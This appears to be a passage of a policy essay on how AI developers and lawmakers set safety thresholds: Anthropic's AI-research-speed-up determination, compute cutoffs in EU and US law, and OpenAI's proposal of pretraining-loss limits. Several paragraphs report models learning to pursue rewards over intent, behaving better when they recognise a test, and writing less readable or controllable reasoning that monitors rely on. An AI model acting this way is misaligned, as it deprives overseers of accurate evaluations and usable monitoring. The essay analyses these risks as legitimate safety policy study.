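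METR also had to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It guessed AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's share.

That guess makes more difference than it seems to. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would have reached a pace of 1.2 without AI. The speed-up from AI is then

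*2 / 1.2 = 1.67*

which is well short of double. For AI to have doubled the pace on this reasoning, Anthropic would have to be going about 2.7 times as fast as before. That is within the range that would not have surprised METR, but far from its central estimate. The policy asks for a doubling compared with both the past and the pace Anthropic would expect without AI, so someone who reads it strictly could accept all of METR's central figures and conclude that Anthropic had not crossed. Cotra reads the policy as asking for a doubling over the fastest earlier pace that AI could plausibly have caused, and on that reading METR's figures are enough.

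Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work, estimating in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and a researcher who writes an experiment in an hour may still wait days for it to run. But in Cotra's model, doubling progress would require a speedup of roughly ten times, so the polls and the index conflict less than they seem to.

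The words "observe or expect" gave Anthropic the most freedom. Including expectations makes sense because a model's test scores show how productive its developers were months earlier, so a company that waits for a year of doubled scores will prepare too late. But the policy doesn't specify how far ahead to look. If a company's pace is 1.6 times its old pace and the ratio rises by 0.1 each month, it will reach two in four months, so the company has crossed the threshold only if it looks at least four months ahead. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or when it expected them, and forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not describe.

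### What crossing the threshold changed

Anthropic did not pause, and its policy didn't require it to. Under the policy, the company will respond to this threshold by carrying out ambitious security research, logging and analysing all critical AI development, and examining its models systematically for dangerous goals. It also plans to make its own testers better at breaking its safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic had already announced in April that it had launched the security projects.

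Two days after the determination, the only visible consequence was Anthropic's statement that it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. Its policy requires a risk report every three to six months, so the next one is due by the middle of February 2027.

The choice between judging one model and judging the company also affects whether Anthropic must obtain a full external review. It must do so when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The determination of 10 November concerns expected models and an overall pace. If Anthropic continues to find that each model it has built falls short of the threshold, it could have crossed the threshold as a company without having a model that triggers the review.

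A promise to delay depends on the same definition. If Anthropic has developed "or will imminently develop" a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise can apply before the model exists. Anthropic can end the delay by concluding that it no longer has a significant lead. A similar promise applies if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met.

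Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, McCandlish, make the final decision on risk reports and how to respond to them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, receive the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. Outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, but the policy has no such rule for the chief executive or the responsible scaling officer.

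### When doubt led to stricter treatment

Developers have also applied stricter safeguards before they knew whether a model required them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a level of protection called ASL-3, which includes tighter security and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the relevant capability threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models, and it chose to apply the protections before settling the question.

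OpenAI did something similar that July when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on the web, as "High" in biology and chemistry. It turned on the safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it made the same choice about the hacking abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

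A strict rule based on a test score might have produced a worse result in all three cases. If an unreliable test gives a score just below the cutoff, a company that must follow the score releases the model without the extra protection. These companies used their discretion to add protection as a precaution.

The precaution also had fairly small downsides. Filters cost money to run and refuse some legitimate questions, but all three models still went on sale. Without the stricter treatment, Anthropic and OpenAI would have needed to prove that their models were below the threshold, which could have taken months of further testing. Treating the models as if they had crossed it allowed an earlier release. This makes the decision weak evidence of how the companies would act if caution meant giving up a release, though it doesn't make the decision wrong.

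A developer can also declare a stricter standard without fully applying it. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological weapons filters had not covered part of its traffic for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the gap from May 2025, when Anthropic first used the safeguards, to April 2026. The public could see in May 2025 that Anthropic had chosen the stricter category, but could not see the gap.

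### Did judgment serve caution or the company?

On one reading, Anthropic used its judgment in 2026 to be careful. It gave METR unusual access and let it publish an unwelcome finding about the August report. It then announced that it had crossed its threshold, although some of the evidence still fell short of a doubling in pace and most of the researchers involved had leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. Its chief executive had called on the industry in September to slow down. The February wording would have required Anthropic to find a particular model capable of doubling the pace, and by its own assessment Mythos 5.2 was not that model.

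The other reading is that Anthropic made each judgment in the way that least constrained it. It made the threshold harder to cross in July, described an almost twofold speed-up as less than twofold in August, and declared the threshold crossed in November, when crossing it no longer stopped a release. Anthropic announced the crossing in a prospectus. American law makes companies liable to investors for misleading statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers had a reason to disclose the crossing that had little to do with safety. Investors may also like to hear that a company's products are speeding up its research.

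The evidence partly supports both explanations. The July revision has a sound rationale, and a company that only wanted to avoid the threshold would be unlikely to have declared it crossed four months later. But the public description in August was more reassuring than the private one, which is difficult to explain as caution. Anthropic has not yet faced a case in which its judgment about this threshold required a large sacrifice, so its behaviour so far doesn't show what it would do in one.

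Anthropic already has some of the missing evidence. It could publish whether its July figures would have met the April wording. If so, the revision decided the August result; otherwise, it made no difference. Anthropic could also publish the dates when staff drafted the revision and first calculated a speed-up near two, which would show whether they knew the likely result when they changed the rule. METR, which saw the private report, could check the figures and the dates without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

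The November determination is easier to test because it rests on a forecast. Anthropic could deposit that forecast with METR, including the models it covers, the pace it predicts and the date by which it expects a doubling. If the doubling arrived on time, Anthropic would have shown that it could recognise a crossing before it was visible in the scores. If the predicted pace never appeared, Anthropic would have to explain why it had made that forecast in the week it amended its prospectus.

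## Can a limit set by law or agreed among companies hold?

Anthropic could rewrite its threshold twice in 2026 because nobody else had to agree. A company would have to persuade a legislature or regulator to loosen a legal limit, or its competitors to loosen an industry agreement. Either kind of limit needs a quantity that everyone measures the same way. Lawmakers have chosen training compute, which is easy to count. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed pretraining loss, which tracks what a model can do more closely but is harder for outsiders to check.

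### Compute thresholds in law

Developers can estimate the compute for pretraining with a standard approximation:

*C = 6 × N × D*

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it trains on. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the cutoff in European law but below the ones in American state laws.

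| Law | Cutoff | What crossing it requires | Who can change the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 to 2025 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government on training and safety tests | The commerce secretary, or any later president |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Testing, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects |
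| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | A report on each new model, and reports of safety incidents | The state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties, due to start in January 2027 | The state legislature |

President Joe Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Revoking it didn't require him to dispute anyone's count or reinterpret the cutoff.

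None of these cutoffs forbids a release. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the European Union. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the cutoff as a systemic risk, using criteria such as test results and the number of users. The developer can ask it to reconsider after six months.

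The Commission therefore has discretion on both sides of the cutoff, as mortgage lenders did at a credit score of 620. The cutoff still determines who has to make the case. The developer has to show that a model above 10^25 should be exempt, and the Commission has to show that a model below it should have the extra duties.

California's officials have less freedom. From 2027 a state department must review the definition of a frontier model every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. A developer would find it harder to get this cutoff changed in its favour, but the state will also be slower to correct it. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions on training, whereas the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

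Even a count of operations requires a decision about what to include. The AI Act counts the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data. California's definition mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, but it doesn't mention artificial data. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for training and 3 × 10^25 to generate data for it, the total is above 10^26 only if both are counted.

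### Why 10^25 and 10^26?

Lawmakers didn't derive either figure from a level of harm, and both make more sense when compared with the models that existed in 2023. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Biden's cutoff was five times as high, so his order would apply mainly to future models. In December 2023, European negotiators set theirs at half of GPT-4's estimated compute, which covered the strongest models already on sale. California and New York later used the American figure, much as regulators in other industries have copied one another's risk limits.

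A cutoff chosen this way gets looser every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. By then it will be below the European cutoff as well, with the same capabilities. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the figure as algorithms and hardware improve.

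Anthropic has supplied some evidence that the American figure is already out of date. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures, adds that the company has been asking for a legal cutoff of 10^25 since June.

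Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supported McCandlish's statement in an article of 4 December. He wrote that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research. This isn't independent confirmation, and an outsider would need Anthropic's training records to check the claim. But it is plausible, because with efficiency tripling each year, 4 × 10^25 operations in late 2026 achieve about as much as 10^27 did in late 2023.

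Anthropic wouldn't necessarily escape California's law, because a company that has trained even one model above the cutoff of 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer and keeps some duties. But California requires a report only with new models above the cutoff, so a developer could release its most capable model without one if training it took less compute. Lowering the cutoff to 10^25 would help for a while, but at the same rate of progress, better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for a given capability tenfold in just over two years.

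### What pretraining loss measures

A limit based on loss would avoid this problem, because a more efficient algorithm lowers the loss just as more compute does. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, *p*, and averages the results over all *n* tokens:

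*loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p*

If a model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and the next a probability of 0.25, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.04. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is 2.83 here. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

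OpenAI published the loss of thirteen models. These are four of them:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki didn't name a cutoff. A company can calculate its loss precisely, but progress in understanding and monitoring models is much harder to put into numbers, so somebody has to judge whether it has reached the agreed milestone.

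According to 机器之心, Pachocki chose loss because it summarises many abilities in one number and can still track improvement after models reach top scores on ordinary tests. A falling loss may also be a sign of new abilities that nobody has thought to test. And developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning starts, whereas they can't run most tests of dangerous abilities until the model is finished.

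Testers also have fewer choices to make when they measure loss, because they need only the model and a text. They don't have to decide how hard to push the model, which tools to give it or whether an evasive answer counts as a lie, all of which affected xAI's scores.

Negotiators would have to decide quickly where to set the limits. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. If developers agreed not to go below a loss of 0.70, OpenAI's unreleased model would be 0.032 above the limit. The company would reach the limit in about seventeen months at the old pace, but in less than three at the new one.

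### Whose text should developers use?

The companies' published loss figures can't yet serve as a common limit because they are on different scales. OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase, which outsiders don't have. Anthropic reported a loss of 0.313 for its oldest model, Claude 1, less than half the 0.761 that OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra. On a common scale, the lower loss would mean that Claude 1 is the better model, though it dates from March 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra from November 2026. A shared cutoff of 0.5 would restrict every Claude model and no OpenAI model.

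Part of the difference may come from how each model divides a text into tokens. If one model splits a 100-character passage into 20 tokens with an average loss of 1.0 per token, and another splits it into 25 with an average loss of 0.8, both have a total loss of 20 over the passage, even though the second has a lower average. Dividing the total by the number of characters gives 0.2 for both. A common rule would have to specify this calculation as well as the text.

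Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists two obvious problems with the measure: models differ in their tokens and training data, and it covers only pretraining. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of how the company measured it. Recent models train on more code than older ones, so a test on code could exaggerate their progress. OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of test text.

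An outside body could solve much of this by keeping a new set of texts secret and running every company's model on it, as New York's central graders did with exam papers. Companies would have to give that body access to the unfinished models they guard closely. Pachocki wrote that even publishing the loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

### Models with the same loss but different abilities

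Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's loss figures in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it doesn't capture anything a model learns through reinforcement learning.

机器之心 reports the figures he used. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same index METR used when it studied the company's pace.

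| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1's capability score is 15.5 points higher because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also share the same loss, 0.279, but their capability scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

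Developers can't avoid this by adjusting the cutoff. The relationship between loss and ability also changes over time. METR found that OpenAI's capability scores had accelerated much less than its loss since early 2026. The same limit may therefore correspond to a different level of danger next year.

### A score that nobody needs to be good

Kaplan next objects that developers could game a loss limit. In schools and banks, people improved a score to get past a cutoff, whereas a developer under a loss limit would want a worse score. Kaplan argues that it could get one easily, because ordinary training choices can make loss look worse without weakening the finished model. A company could make those choices without lying.

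In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives a deliberately silly example of how poorly loss can reflect ability. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every token containing it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

Customers don't pay for low loss, so reporting a high loss doesn't hurt a company's sales. A general capability score is harder to lower deliberately, because the company would have to sell a worse product or misreport the result, and an auditor would have a better chance of catching a false report. But a company could still test a good product with weak settings, so a capability score doesn't remove the problem of eliciting a model's full ability.

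Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards reinforcement learning. They could pretrain a smaller model up to the limit and then do much more reinforcement learning. He thinks this may be the more dangerous way to improve a model, because a badly designed reward can teach it to pursue a high score instead of doing what people want. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

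A cap on pretraining could make models less safe if more pretraining makes them easier to align. Anthropic compared four models that went through the same training after pretraining, using an automated audit that rated how often each behaved in ways its developers didn't intend. The scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the smallest model), 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

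That is weak evidence from four models, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was in a test, and may have behaved better because of that. OpenAI, by contrast, is concerned that models become harder to monitor as loss falls, because they can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became somewhat less readable, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning on request. Kaplan answers that the models developers use as monitors will improve too. Neither company has shown which risk is larger.

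A limit might also delay progress less than it appears to. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's warning that developers could use the time below a limit to find better training methods. Once they met the milestone and the limit moved, they could jump ahead using what they had learned.

### How much would a limit slow progress?

Ivanov tried to estimate what happens to models whose loss stays the same. The study covered 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each one's loss before later training, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a straight-line relationship:

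*capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date*

The coefficient *c* shows how fast capability scores rise at a fixed loss. It came to 6.9 points a year. The best models of this kind were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so

*6.9 / 13.3 = 0.52*

or 52 per cent of the usual speed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 to 75 per cent. On these figures, developers who would otherwise gain 20 points in a year and a half would need almost three years under a loss limit. The limit would slow them considerably but wouldn't stop them.

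The result also depends on the baseline. The research group Epoch estimates that frontier models in general gain 16.6 points a year, and dividing by that figure gives 42 per cent. Ivanov's baseline is better for this purpose because it compares reasoning models that have downloadable weights with others of the same type. The study found nearly the same result whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture, which makes Ord's worry about code less serious, at least for these models.

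Ivanov thinks the 52 per cent may not apply to the leading companies. They had no loss limit during the study, so they divided their effort between pretraining and later training as they liked. Under a limit, they would put much more into later training, and progress at a fixed loss would probably speed up. Ivanov therefore treats a halving as the most a limit could achieve. The estimate also assumes that nobody deliberately makes their loss look worse.

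### Kaplan's alternative and the case for a simple limit

Kaplan wants developers to keep tracking loss as an early warning, along with the abilities of finished models, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would catch o3, which a loss limit misses. But developers would then have to agree on how to measure each quantity and what to do when the results conflict. In 2026, Anthropic and METR had a lot of trouble measuring how much AI speeds up AI research.

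Kaplan hasn't named cutoffs either, but his preferred measures would not obviously favour his own company. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, so a limit of 178 would restrict Anthropic first. The comparison isn't quite fair to OpenAI, because Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the settings available to the public.

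A limit that applied only to releases would be inadequate because it would not cover models that companies use internally. By November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3, almost seven points more than Fable 5.2, and the company was already using it. Kaplan suggests two checks on such models. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow. Developers would also wait a number of days after training a new model before using it for AI research, so that evaluators had time to test it.

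The waiting period comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 30 November he also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks while it worked on security and alignment. The delay sets Anthropic back in a fast-moving market, and outsiders can check its length if they can find out when training began. But no score triggered the delay, and Anthropic could have chosen two weeks or none.

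The best argument for a loss limit is that developers might agree on one. Mowshowitz accepts that the measure has problems but still wants every major developer to publish it, even if at first the figures can be compared only within one company's series of models. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Another METR employee thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

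Developers could combine the two approaches by setting a loss limit now and adding a capability limit for models that gain a lot from later training. In the OpenAI example, a developer would have needed permission for any model with a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 145. GPT-4.5 would have crossed the loss limit and o3 the capability limit. A company could still evade the limits, but it would have to game both measures to do so.

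Any agreement would come later than the commitment argument calls for, because OpenAI and Anthropic have already measured their latest models. Negotiators for each company would know roughly how long it had before a proposed limit affected it, and a company close to the limit would have a reason to ask for a lower loss figure or a different test. If the companies instead agreed on a series of limits well ahead of their current models, they would know less about which company each limit would stop first.

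### Political control of the gate

The companies already have a forum for such negotiations. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI), agreeing to meet regularly to establish safety standards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested that discussing perplexity could help them do this.

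Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor should check them again. A committee of independent board members should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

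The accord goes further than some companies' safety policies did, particularly on internal auditing. But it sets no score that a model must reach and no level of risk that should stop a release. It creates no legal duties, and no government body enforces it. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. If an auditor finds that a company's controls have failed, the company's board decides what to do. If each company also chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor will have the same incentive to please its client as the agencies that rated CDOs had.

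Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text does not rule out later laws. A limit agreed among these six companies would not cover Chinese developers, so the signatories would have a reason to abandon it if they began to lose customers.

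That month, Senate negotiators were drafting a stronger measure that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so it could have removed the compute thresholds in California and New York. On the day of the accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and that senators might not introduce a bill before the November election.

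Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, also tried to get the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety reviews, but a Republican objection blocked it. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 1 October 2026).

The companies got a voluntary accord in the same week that mandatory reviews failed, which could suggest regulatory capture, but Carpenter and Moss would want more evidence. Trump had opposed new AI safety rules, and senators may have objected for reasons unrelated to the companies.

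A law that let officials block models could also lead to a different kind of capture, in which a president uses safety decisions to punish a company. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", and an official who wanted to please the president might judge Anthropic's models more harshly than xAI's. A published cutoff would give Anthropic some protection, because the company could point to a competitor's model that the government had allowed despite a worse score. The cutoff would also protect the public if an official wanted to favour a company.

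The Trump administration's own testing programme is less open. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes a framework that officials reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. Companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release, and the threshold is classified. Officials may have a good reason for secrecy, since a published threshold for hacking or biological weapons could reveal what the government fears most. But if officials moved the threshold to suit one company, its competitors and the public couldn't see the change, whereas anyone can look up a change to an official discount rate.
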